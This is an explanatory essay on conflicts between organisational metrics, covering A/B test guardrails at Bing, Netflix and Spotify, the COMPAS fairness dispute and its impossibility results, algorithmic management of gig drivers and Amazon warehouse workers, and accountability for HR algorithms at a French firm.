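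A weight also records a priority without the reason for it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make this objection to all methods that represent values as rankings or utility functions. Such methods make a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste. The shop might give satisfaction a weight of 0.6 because it fears losing customers to a rival, or because it believes it owes people honest advice. If the rival goes bankrupt, the weight should fall in the first case but not the second, and a new manager who finds 0.6 in the software can't tell which applies. Edelman and colleagues want models that keep the reasons attached to the values, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

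### What better measurement can settle

Some conflicts between metrics disappear when people measure for longer. The best-known example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Queries rose because people had to search again, and revenue rose because the advertisements became more useful relative to the search results. Bing's executives had set share of queries and revenue per search as their two main long-term goals, so on a naive reading of those goals the bug was a success.

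Kohavi and colleagues resolved the puzzle by splitting the total number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a visit that ends after half an hour without activity. The experimenters set the number of users when they divide people into groups, so that number can't count as a result. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster and still finish their task. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion.

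In an invented example, 100 users each make 10 visits a month with 2 queries per visit, for a total of 2,000 queries. The bug raises queries per visit to 2.2 and the total to 2,200. If poor results later reduce visits to 9 per user, the total falls to 1,980, lower than at the start. Bing afterwards made its results worse on purpose to study the effect. Sigerson and colleagues recount that users worked harder to complete the same tasks and gradually came back less often.

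The experts at their workshop thought that complete reversals of this kind were rare. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, managers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Reversals were more common in experiments on content quality, on pricing, and on getting players of online games to spend more. Facebook, for instance, switched off some of its measures against clickbait for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most metrics, so a two-week test would have favoured the clickbait, but after two years they were less active.

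Most of this evidence comes from the platforms themselves. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, because companies run long experiments mainly on their most important changes. In every example, "long-term" refers to the company's own success. Users might keep using a product they regret using, and a two-year experiment on activity wouldn't detect that regret.

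Netflix also uses old experiments to choose weights. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how its researchers used 123 past tests to compare rules for launching a change. They estimated how much each rule would have improved the "north star", the metric the company ultimately wants to raise. The best rule used a new weighted combination of metrics, which Netflix adopted and had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

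Choosing these weights is a factual question about which short-term metrics predict the north star, so they can look odd to anyone who reads them as a statement of values. In a Netflix example from *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), the best score for tests with fewer than about two million users per group puts all its weight on clicks. In larger tests, plays also receive a weight, which grows with the number of users. The company's priorities are the same in both cases, but a larger test measures a noisy metric more precisely. The method requires a north star, so past experiments can't supply the weights if the shop's sales and service teams disagree about what the shop is ultimately for.

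Calculated scores can also be hard to explain. The workshop's experts preferred simple ones, because colleagues stop trusting a score when nobody can tell them why it changed. They treated test results as one input among several, alongside judgements of costs and benefits that the metrics don't measure.

### Guardrails

A service manager who distrusts weights may prefer to limit how far satisfaction can fall, whatever X does for sales. Experimenters call a metric used this way a guardrail. If she allows a fall of 1.5, X passes and the shop releases it for its sales, but if she allows only 0.5, X fails and the shop releases Y. The calculation no longer uses the weight of 4/9, but the choice now depends on the size of the permitted fall, which experiments don't supply either.

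A limit implies that a fall in satisfaction doesn't matter until it reaches the permitted amount, and that no gain in sales could make up for a larger fall. Few people would describe their values this way, but the rule is useful to an organisation because the service team can stop a release without first proving that unhappy customers cost money.

Limits also cause statistical trouble, because chance affects every metric. Suppose the shop has ten independent guardrails and blocks a change if any of them shows a significant fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each. The chance of at least one false alarm for a change that harms nothing is:

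1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The shop would block four harmless changes in ten. A stricter version asks for positive evidence that each metric has not fallen by more than its limit. Experimenters usually plan a test so that it has 80 per cent power, which here means an 80 per cent chance of finding that evidence when the change is in fact harmless. If all ten guardrails must pass, the chance that a harmless change gets through is:

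0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, developed a rule for the music service Spotify that takes this into account. Spotify's system recommends releasing a change only if:

1. at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has improved significantly;
2. every guardrail, such as minutes of podcasts played, shows that it has not fallen by more than its limit;
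3. no metric has become significantly worse, including extra ones such as the share of users whose app crashes;
4. the experiment itself passes checks, for example that the groups are the right size.

When Spotify tests a change on several success metrics, a useless change has several chances to look good by luck, so the company divides the 5 per cent risk of a false success among them. A good change also has another chance to fail with each guardrail metric that is added. To keep an overall power of 80 per cent with ten guardrails and one success test, the experimenters divide the 20 per cent risk that a good change fails by eleven. Each test then has a risk of under 2 per cent, or a power of about 98 per cent. By the usual formula for sample size, a guardrail needs more than twice as many users at that power as it would at 80 per cent.

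Schultzberg and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. The system recommended a truly good change about 26 per cent of the time without any correction and 86 per cent of the time with theirs. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, examined 1,296 real experiments at Spotify and found a median of two success metrics and four guardrails. Metrics within an experiment were hardly correlated, so calculations that assume independent guardrails are a fair approximation there. Under that assumption, four guardrails with 80 per cent power each would all pass a harmless change only 41 per cent of the time.

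The corrections help protect the company's decisions from chance, but they don't determine which metrics should be guardrails. Schultzberg remarks that a team with ten success metrics has usually failed to set priorities, and that no statistical method can fix this. The earlier paper mentions that experimenters hesitate to make some metrics guardrails because the test would need too many users. The number of users needed to protect a value therefore depends on how noisy its metric is. Detecting a rare but serious harm, such as a few customers a year going into debt because of the shop's recommendations, takes an enormous test, while a trivial harm that shows up in every visit can be detected with far fewer users.

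AI agents now apply such rules. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in which agents propose changes to the recommendations, write the code, run the A/B tests and judge the results. In three weeks, three of these automated workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for release. Each line of business has its own guardrails, and the system combines several business objectives into one weighted "exchange" score, so that a single bad figure doesn't automatically block a change. Severe damage still blocks it, but a change that does moderate damage goes to human reviewers and can go ahead if the gain is large enough.

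Kuaishou's engineers want to avoid rejecting good changes because of noise, which is sensible given the arithmetic above. But if a large gain can override a guardrail, reviewers need some idea of how much gain justifies a given amount of damage. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that makes this trade-off explicit. It scores each change by its weighted gains on core metrics and its damage to guardrails, with a setting, λ, that controls the penalty for damage.

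In the online shop, suppose sales is the core metric, satisfaction is a guardrail, and the penalty applies only to damage. X then scores 3 − λ and Y scores 0.5, because Y's improvement in satisfaction adds nothing to its score. X wins unless λ is at least 2.5. Under the simple weighted score, X stopped winning once satisfaction counted 1.25 times as much as sales. Calling satisfaction a guardrail therefore doubles the weight it needs to stop X, although the word suggests extra protection.

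### The COMPAS dispute

Companies can choose their own weights and limits, but no choice of weights could have satisfied both metrics in a 2016 dispute over American courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. It found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with that score were later arrested at similar rates.

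The two claims sound contradictory, but they concern different fractions. ProPublica started from the people who stayed out of trouble and asked how many of them the score had marked as high risk. This is the false positive rate. Northpointe started from the people marked as high risk and asked how many were arrested later. Statisticians call this precision, or positive predictive value. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity in 2017 that connects them, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) restates:

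false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who are arrested again, and the miss rate is the share of people arrested again whom the score did not mark. Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both of two invented groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The identity follows from counting people.

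| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again (base rate 0.5 and 0.3) | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, marked high risk (miss rate 0.4) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone marked high risk (precision 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Marked high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

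The gap between 40 and 17 per cent appears without any prejudice in the software. A court that wants to close it must accept a difference somewhere else. If the score marks only 17 per cent of the people in group A who are not arrested again, at the same precision, it will miss 74 per cent of those who are, instead of 40. If the court accepts a false positive rate of 40 per cent in group B, with the same miss rate, precision drops from 60 to 39 per cent. A "high risk" label would then be wrong more often than right for members of group B, and a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret it.

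Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores, where, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent are arrested again in each group. They found only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. The identity shows why these work for a yes-or-no label. With perfect prediction, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero for everyone. With equal base rates, the right-hand side is the same for both groups.

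According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), designers of a calibrated score can only choose how to divide a fixed amount of unfairness between two kinds of imbalance, one among people who are arrested again and the other among people who aren't. Someone has to choose that split, and the mathematics doesn't favour either group.

The arithmetic also takes the base rates as given. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so part of the difference between recorded rates of 0.5 and 0.3 may come from policing. Critics can therefore accept the proof and still dispute the base rates.

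### Replies to the impossibility results

Some researchers answer that the proofs concern exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. *Embracing Contradiction* cites a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues, who found that the theoretical results often overstate the conflict in practice. A court that tolerates small differences in precision and error rates may be able to satisfy several criteria approximately, and this tends to get easier as predictions improve. The argument is strongest where base rates are similar across groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives a trade-off between fairness and predictive power in which the more base rates differ, the more fairness people must give up for the same predictive power.

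Others require different kinds of fairness at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) explains that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that designers can sometimes calibrate the scores and also equalise the error rates of the decisions based on them. This addresses ProPublica's criticism of unequal error rates and gives judges scores that mean the same thing for each group. However, Chouldechova's identity implies that a "high risk" label will still have a different precision in each group if base rates differ.

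A further reply drops the assumption that people behave the same under any rule. In a 2020 model by Jung and colleagues, people decide whether to commit a crime partly based on how the rule will treat them. If the evidence about individuals has the same distribution in both groups, the rule that minimises crime also equalises the error rates, though not precision. The model illustrates that a court's rule may affect the base rates, but it is of little use to a court whose evidence is better for one group than for the other.

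A court cannot avoid the choice by checking more criteria, either. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for employment, there is evidence of discrimination if a protected group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. Among the invented defendants, 50 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B get the favourable result, which is not being marked high risk. The ratio is 71 per cent, so a score with equal precision and equal miss rates fails this test too.

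*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies that report a single fairness metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. It cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues in which a correction to hiring data seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. When they used data from a field audit of employers instead, a gap of about 10 per cent remained.

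### Arithmetic, scarcity and principle

Metrics conflicted at the shop, at Spotify and in the courts, but for different reasons. It helps to ask what would end each conflict.

When base rates differ between groups, it is mathematically impossible for imperfect predictions to have both equal precision and equal error rates across those groups. Asking a team to deliver both only encourages it to hide the failure. Better predictions and smaller differences in base rates reduce the conflict, but while it remains, somebody has to choose which difference to accept.

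Other conflicts arise because resources are scarce. If satisfaction with X fell because the extra orders overwhelmed the shop's delivery drivers, the shop could hire more drivers and keep both sales and satisfaction high. The conflict among Spotify's guardrails arises partly for this reason, since a test with enough users can have many guardrails and still let good changes through. People then need to argue about how many resources to add and who should provide them.

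But suppose X sells more by steering people towards goods that they later regret buying. The sales team can argue, in line with Boltanski and Thévenot's market order, that a purchase is the best proof of what somebody wants, while the service team can argue that a shop shouldn't profit from a moment's weakness. More drivers won't help, because the teams disagree on principle. They can compromise, perhaps by letting customers cancel within a week, but an analyst can't calculate which team is right.

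Most disputes combine arithmetic, principle and money. In the COMPAS case, arithmetic forces a choice between kinds of error, but opinions about which error is worse rest on principle. Money affects how much the choice matters. If a "high risk" label led to help with housing and work instead of jail, a false positive would do far less harm, even with the same percentages.

The value of Stark's friction depends on why the metrics conflict. When resources are scarce, an argument between teams may reveal a way to meet both goals with less. When principles conflict, friction makes the people who set a weight or a limit defend it to those who disagree. When the conflict is mathematical, friction cannot resolve it directly, although a critic may still notice that a base rate reflects policing as well as crime.

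### Algorithms as reality tests

In 2022, Jean-Marie John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué connected this debate with Boltanski's work. Machine learning software learns from past cases how to judge new ones. They treat it as a reality test, because it turns facts about people into a ranking that others take as a measure of their merits. A company may want competent and motivated recruits, but its data contain only degrees and previous jobs, so the software's designers must decide which facts stand for which qualities. People can dispute that decision as long as they can see it. For example, an old German credit dataset describes 1,000 applicants by 20 variables, such as whether their work is skilled, and a rejected applicant can dispute any of them.

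Fairness metrics are a form of what John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué call "realist" criticism. Critics of this kind use categories that institutions already maintain, such as gender and race, and want the same test with fewer errors. In Boltanski and Thévenot's example, school pupils criticise an examination in this way when they want it marked anonymously. Such corrections may mainly help the best-placed members of a disadvantaged group, and they overlook people whose disadvantage fits no official category.

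Boltanski distinguishes "reality", the categories that institutions keep stable, from the "world", everything that happens, which always exceeds those categories. Some designers try to overcome the limits of categories by collecting more data about the world. Chinese researchers studying loans used records of online shopping, phone use, movements and social media posts, which made lending fairer to applicants with lower incomes and less education. But when a model uses thousands of small behavioural traces, even its designers may be unable to say which quality it rewards. Court staff could see the questions behind a risk score, and sometimes adjusted the answers, but a borrower rejected because of a pattern in his phone records has nothing comparable to challenge. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué, following Boltanski, regard this as a form of domination in which experts keep changing the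 test, so that critics never catch up.

They propose a "critical space" alongside the algorithm, where designers, users and outsiders would examine it in four steps:

1. They break the objective down, asking for instance what a "good" candidate is and who decided.
2. They change the data about invented candidates and watch whether the decision changes.
3. They look for stable patterns and name them. They might find that the model favours people who smile in a video interview, even though those who also shop impulsively turn out to be poor employees.
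4. They discuss whether the company should use such a category, and find out who the people in it are.

The proposal would reopen questions that a weight or a cut-off settles, and would give people outside the technical team some of the lateral accountability that Stark admired. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué describe their argument as mainly speculative, and they were still building an experimental version when they wrote. The steps could reveal what a model rewards, but a company could keep rewarding it. People who smile at interviews or shop on impulse would also find it harder to complain than the hospital's patients, who had an association to do it for them, because they don't know that they are a group.

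## Ratings, quotas and accountability on platforms and in warehouses, 2018 to 2026

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate and discipline work. A driver who finds passengers through an app works under it. She knows that passengers rate her and that she can lose the work if her average is low, whereas a rejected borrower may never learn which of his habits counted against him. Her difficulty is finding someone who will explain a decision against her and has the power to change it.

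By 2018 Stark was revising his account of organisation to fit companies like Uber, which own no taxis and treat their drivers as independent contractors. He and the sociologist Elizabeth Watkins compared such companies to a Möbius strip, a twisted band with no separate inside and outside, because the drivers are not part of the firm but it would have nothing to sell without them.

### Customers who do a manager's work

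In *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy*, Stark and Pais (2021) ask how a company can manage people who don't belong to it. They argue that platforms "co-opt" people by making use of what they do for their own reasons. For example, Uber can use a passenger's two-star rating of a driver in place of a supervisor's opinion, even though the passenger isn't acting for Uber and has been given no authority over the driver.

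The software then turns ratings into rankings. A rating compares a person with a standard, such as five stars for excellent service, whereas a ranking compares her with other people. Suppose a lamp seller averages 4.7 stars and ranks eighth in a list that shows ten sellers on its first page. If three competitors improve from 4.6 to 4.8, she drops to eleventh and most shoppers never see her, even though her lamps and her customers' opinion of them have not changed. Platforms update such lists almost continuously, so a seller can lose a good position at any time.

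Platforms also change their terms and formulas often, with little notice. Stark and Pais regard this uncertainty as a means of control, because people who don't know how the company will judge them next month have to keep guessing what it wants. In Stark's earlier work, a firm used several standards at once because its market was uncertain, whereas a platform company creates much of the uncertainty itself, and sellers and drivers have to hedge against it.

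Stark and Vanden Broeck (2024), in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, compare platforms with two older ways of organising work. One is the factory under "scientific management", the programme of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed workers to find the most efficient way to do each job. The other is the project team, as used at the web-design firm NetKnowHow.

| | Factory | Project team | Platform |
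|---|---|---|---|
| Main task of management | Supervise workers | Coordinate specialists | Co-opt many kinds of user |
| Promise | Efficiency | Flexibility | Immediate service |
| Who owes reasons to whom | Subordinates to superiors | Colleagues to one another | Each party can refer the question to another |

One company can manage in all three ways. Stark and Vanden Broeck think Amazon, for example, runs its distribution centres by scientific management, its research projects by collaboration and its platforms by algorithm.

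Stark and Pais usefully describe accountability on platforms as "deflected", but their claim that "no one is accountable" goes too far. A driver faces consequences, though she may get no chance to explain herself. The company's managers could explain themselves, and although neither the driver nor her passenger can make them do so, a court or a regulator might.

### From one star to a closed account

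In a hypothetical case, a ride-hailing company closes the account of any driver whose last 100 ratings average less than 4.60. Maria's average is exactly 4.60. The app directs her over a flooded bridge, so she drives round it, and her passenger misses his train and gives her one star. That rating replaces an old five-star one, and her average drops to 4.56. The company closes her account, and she could ask several people for the reason.

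| What happens | Who could give a reason | What that person can say |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger gives one star | The passenger | He was late, and he didn't know that it could cost her the work |
| Software averages the ratings | The engineers who wrote the formula | It treats all drivers alike, and somebody else set the limit |
| The average falls below 4.60 | The manager who chose the limit | Passengers judge the drivers, and the company respects their judgement |
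| Maria receives a standard message that closes her account | The support agent who answers her email | He can see the average but can't reopen the account |
| Maria protests | The company's lawyer | She is an independent contractor and accepted the terms |

Each of these people can give a reasonable-sounding answer without discussing the flood. Stark's Hungarian managers had a different answer for each person who questioned them. Maria has one question, but several people each know only part of the answer, and she may not be able to reach most of them. In a study of eBay that Stark and Pais discuss, buyers stayed anonymous while anyone could look up a seller's record. Sellers worried that one more bad review would automatically lower their status, and felt they had nobody to justify themselves to.

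The manager's answer is the weakest. If the passenger had given Maria four stars, her total would have been 459 and her average 4.59, so she would still have lost her account. The passenger might have meant four stars as praise. The company decided that a driver with many good ratings was not good enough, and that nobody would review the case before the message went out. A regulator or a drivers' association would do best to start by asking about those two decisions.

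### Following the app or using judgement

Janet Vertesi and Diana Enriquez, sociologists who worked together at Princeton University, disagree that platforms have left heterarchy behind. In *The Ghost of Middle Management* (2025), they argue that gig firms, which hire people job by job through an app, are heterarchies whose friction falls on the workers.

Vertesi and Enriquez begin with American companies of the 1990s, which cut middle managers to save money and expected the remaining staff to use their initiative. Someone who bent a rule to solve an unexpected problem could expect praise. Gig firms started without middle managers at all. Their software took over the parts of management that are easy to calculate, such as scheduling and tracking. Vertesi and Enriquez call the rest "situated" management, which means responding to whatever is happening on the spot. The software wasn't programmed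 to do this, so drivers did it without pay.

The evidence comes from interviews in 2019 with forty drivers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. One driver built elaborate spreadsheets to work out when to work. Another spent four or five hours every morning trying to get a shift, because Amazon released shifts at random times. Some paid outside firms to get shifts for them. Drivers took screenshots to prove that they had delivered parcels in places without a phone signal. They also traded advice in online groups, including the number of a customer service agent who would answer questions that the standard replies didn't cover.

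A manager in an ordinary firm might do all of this as part of the job. The drivers did it while facing two standards, one that rewards following the app and another that rewards good judgement. Maria risks a penalty whether she follows the route on her screen to a flooded bridge and arrives late, or goes round and departs from her instructions. No manager is responsible for finding out why she did it. The company gets its passenger or parcel across town and saves a manager's salary.

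This changes Stark's claim that friction between standards helps an organisation under uncertainty, because the benefit goes to whoever has the authority to act on the disagreement. The merger trader Max could act on a price that contradicted his estimate, and designers at NetKnowHow could fight for their idea of a good page. A gig driver feels a similar friction but can't change the route, the formula or the limit.

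The interviews support this account of what drivers do and how it feels, but they can't show how often companies penalise drivers for using their judgement. Vertesi and Enriquez use them to illustrate a new way to read existing research. They also recognise that many gig workers take pride in being their own boss, which the management scholar Lindsey Cameron captured in the phrase "good bad job".

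Whether such a firm is a heterarchy depends on the definition. Vertesi and Enriquez emphasise that several standards are present at once, but Stark also requires lateral accountability, and the company does not have to give its drivers reasons for its decisions. Stark and Pais's "deflected" accountability therefore describes the relationship better. But that term leaves out how much unpaid management work drivers have to do when nobody answers them, which Vertesi and Enriquez explain.

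### Speed and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

The long dispute over whether Amazon's speed targets cause injuries has shown how hard it can be to get a conflict between two metrics resolved, even in a warehouse. Nobody outside the firm rates Amazon's warehouse workers, and they should find it easier than platform workers to learn who is responsible for what, because they are employees with a manager on the same floor.

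The fullest statement of the case against Amazon is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 people and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon gave them 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

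Workers told the committee that Amazon expected them to complete a set number of tasks an hour, which they called their "rate". People who picked items from shelves reported rates of up to 450. Those who sealed small packages by machine reported 600, or one every six seconds. Software also recorded the time between tasks and started disciplinary procedures against people who fell behind.

To compare injuries, the staff used the standard American formula:

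injury rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Warehouse injury rates count injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In 2023 the rate at Amazon's warehouses was 31 per cent above the industry average. In every year from 2017 to 2023 it was nearly double the rate at all other warehouses. Both figures can be right because the industry average includes Amazon, which is big enough to raise it. For example, if Amazon accounted for half the hours and had a rate of 6, and other warehouses had a rate of 3, the average would be 4.5. Amazon's rate would then be a third above the average and twice that of other warehouses.

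In 2020 Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out what caused injuries. During the pandemic the company had temporarily stopped disciplining people for slowness and given them more time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee staff, the Soteria team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders refused, partly because they worried about "negatively impacting rate/productivity". They then told the team to look for ways to raise productivity without increasing injuries.

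This instruction turned safety from a goal into a guardrail. The team still considered both safety and speed, but it could no longer recommend a safety improvement that reduced output. Suppose a slower pace would cut injuries from 6 to 5 per 100 workers and reduce output by 2 per cent. The team could have recommended this change when its purpose was to reduce injuries, but under the new instruction it would have to drop the idea. It could instead recommend anything that raised output and left injuries at 6.

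Two years later, the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace in the jobs it had studied. Amazon rejected the proposal and had a different team audit the findings. The auditors suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty". Another group, Project Elderwand, had calculated in 2021 how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon tested how a limit would affect customers and decided not to impose one.

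### Amazon's reply

Amazon called the committee's account selective and outdated. It said that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of injuries needing more than basic first aid fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. Deliveries became faster over the same years, and the company argued that injuries should have risen if speed caused them.

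The fall in injuries is good for workers, but it is weak evidence about their pace. Better equipment, such as the adjustable workstations Amazon installed at some sites, could have reduced injuries, and a slower pace could have reduced them further. Faster delivery is also weak evidence about pace, because Amazon said in the same reply that it had sped up deliveries by moving goods closer to customers and removing steps along the way, not by pushing people harder.

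Amazon's objection to Soteria is stronger. Amazon said that its economists had found the study's method flawed, and that a judge in Washington state had also heard evidence about it. After six weeks of testimony, the judge cancelled the state's citations against the company and ruled that regulators had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. Both sides could call and challenge witnesses, so this was a tougher examination than the Senate inquiry, but the ruling did not establish that the pace was safe. Soteria also relied on policies that Amazon introduced during the pandemic, when much else about warehouse work was changing, so its team would have had trouble isolating their effect.

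On Elderwand, Amazon said that it had tried forced breaks and found them ineffective. But the committee objected that the company never adopted the limit on repetitions, and a failed trial of breaks doesn't show whether a limit would have worked.

Amazon also argued that its expectations were reasonable because it bases them on what a site's staff achieve each week. The expectations therefore partly rank workers against each other. If a company set the expected rate at a level that 95 per cent of staff reached, 5 per cent would fall short however fast everyone worked. When people speed up to avoid being in that group, the expected rate rises too. A fixed limit, such as Elderwand's, would stop the rate from continuing to rise.

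The dispute has since moved to New York, which passed laws to protect warehouse workers in 2022 and 2024. On 6 October 2026 the Teamsters announced in *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* that labour and community groups had written to the state's labour department. In early November the department opened an investigation at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. The foundations support the union's campaign. The union says that Amazon has sidestepped one of the laws and ignored the other.

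One of its members, Wajdy Bzezi, woke up one day unable to open his hand after months of grabbing items from a metal shelf. He was off work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. The formula for injury rates would count his case as one, the same as a sprain that needed a doctor and healed within days. The formula can therefore show which warehouses injure more people, but not how much harm they do.

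### What a warehouse manager can change

In Amazon's warehouses, someone on site can sometimes overrule the numbers. Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied this from the workers' side in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse staff for two years and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states.

The workers explained that the system records "time off task" when someone scans nothing for a few minutes, whether because of a trip to the toilet, a stopped conveyor belt or a scanner that has logged its user out. A manager then asks for an explanation, and can clear the record if he believes it or give a warning if he doesn't. One worker said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant dismissal. Several thought it helped to be on good terms with the manager, so two people delayed by the same stopped belt could be treated differently.

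Managers also had their own reasons to edit the data. A worker told Cheon and Erickson that some managers hid hours to improve their team's throughput, the number of items handled divided by the hours worked. A hypothetical team that handles 30,000 items in 200 hours has a throughput of 150 items an hour. If its manager moves 20 of those hours to a task that doesn't count towards throughput, the figure rises to about 167, although nobody has worked faster. Few people can see managers use this discretion.

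The workers also used tricks to keep up their recorded rates. One printed the barcodes of shelves and items and scanned them all while standing still. Another scanned the same book ten times and then shelved ten copies together. Friends scanned items at each other's stations to cover breaks. These tricks protect workers from a metric they consider unfair, but they can also make the job harder. If Amazon bases its expectations on recorded performance, a rate reached by scanning printed barcodes may help set the pace for colleagues who walk to each shelf.

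Clearing a record excuses one worker for one stoppage but does not change the expected rate. The authority to relax the rate belongs to senior leaders, who used it when they suspended discipline for slowness during the pandemic and again when they refused to make the suspension permanent.

| Setting | Who can correct a worker's record | Who can change the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | A floor manager who accepts the explanation | Senior leaders |
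| Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex | No middle manager, though a helpful support agent may step in | The company |
| eBay | Nobody in the firm, because eBay declined to judge disputes over reputation | The company |

A warehouse worker and a Flex driver may handle the same Amazon parcel on the same day, but only the warehouse worker has a manager who can walk over, hear what went wrong and change the record. This advantage is unreliable because it depends on the manager's goodwill and on how busy the shift is.

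Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, and people who join online forums about their job may be more frustrated than their colleagues. All the interviewees worked for Amazon, so the study can't show whether Amazon's competitors give managers more discretion. It does show that someone who can overrule a number may do so to help a worker, to punish one or to improve their own figures, and that workers can rarely predict which.

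## Who answers for decisions made with algorithmic tools, 2011 to 2026

A warehouse worker can ask a manager on the same floor why he received a warning, but people outside the building have more trouble getting an explanation. Suppose a debt charity complains that version X of the imaginary online shop's recommendation tool, released a year earlier, steers people with money problems towards expensive goods on credit. The sales team can reply that revenue rose, and the analysts that customer satisfaction fell by less than its guardrail allowed. The software supplier can reply that the shop chose the settings, and the shop that it relied on the supplier's tests. One employee could remove recommendations, but her manager expected her to check 60 an hour and questioned her whenever she removed more than a few.

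All these replies are true. If the shop had promised to meet one standard, the charity could ask whether X met it. Because the shop uses several, someone there can defend X if it does well on any one of them, and the harm that worries the charity may not be measured by any. Hungarian managers gained a similar advantage from recombinant property. In a firm with many metrics, each team has an answer ready, and colleagues who share an office can deflect a question just as Stark and Pais found strangers doing on platforms.

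### Three meanings of fairness in a French firm

In *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, Coron and Porcher (2026) describe colleagues passing responsibility to one another while they were still building the tools. From January 2016 to September 2017, one of the two researchers was a project manager at "Digix", a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees, and she covertly studied the work while doing it. Their evidence is her notes, more than 230 internal documents and interviews with two data scientists.

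One tool recommended short online courses to employees. Digix had no ratings of earlier courses, so its data scientists assumed that employees who left a course within five minutes had disliked it and that those who logged on several times had enjoyed it, although a bad connection could also explain repeated logins. The other tool compared the words in applicants' CVs with those in job advertisements and gave each CV a score, such as 78 per cent. Digix received more than 100,000 CVs a year, about two-thirds of which did not fit the job, so the tool could save recruiters a lot of reading.

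Everyone involved wanted the tools to be fair, transparent and accountable, but each occupation understood the words differently.

| Group | Fairness | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Accurate and objective results, which need as much data as possible | Explaining why some recommendations were poor | Rests with the person who acts on a recommendation |
| Lawyers | No variables, such as gender, that could lead to direct discrimination | Stating and justifying the data before the project starts | Protecting the firm from legal claims by controlling the data |
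| Human resources staff | Compliance with discrimination law, on the lawyers' advice | Explanations that employees and recruiters can follow and question | Employees and recruiters decide whether to follow a suggestion |

The dispute over gender shows how two of these meanings can conflict. The lawyers wanted to exclude gender, but the data scientists wanted to include it so that they could detect and correct bias in the data. Human resources staff sided with the lawyers, and the tools did not use gender.

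Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and the CV tool passes 240 of the men and 100 of the women. The pass rates are 40 and 25 per cent, a gap worth investigating. If the firm doesn't know applicants' gender, it sees only that the tool passed 340 people out of 1,000. It can then truthfully say that its tool ignores gender. The lawyers' standard is easy to meet and prove, but meeting it this way leaves the firm unable to check the data scientists' standard. Keeping gender out of the scores but in a separate file for audits might have met both standards.

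The accuracy test also involved a choice to treat the recruiters' judgements as correct. For each job, a data scientist compared the tool's top 20 CVs with the recruiters' top 20 and found 84 per cent agreement. The tool discarded one or two in every ten CVs that the recruiters had kept, a rate he considered "socially acceptable". If the recruiters undervalue applicants who have taken time off to raise children, a tool that makes the same mistake scores better on this test than one that does not.

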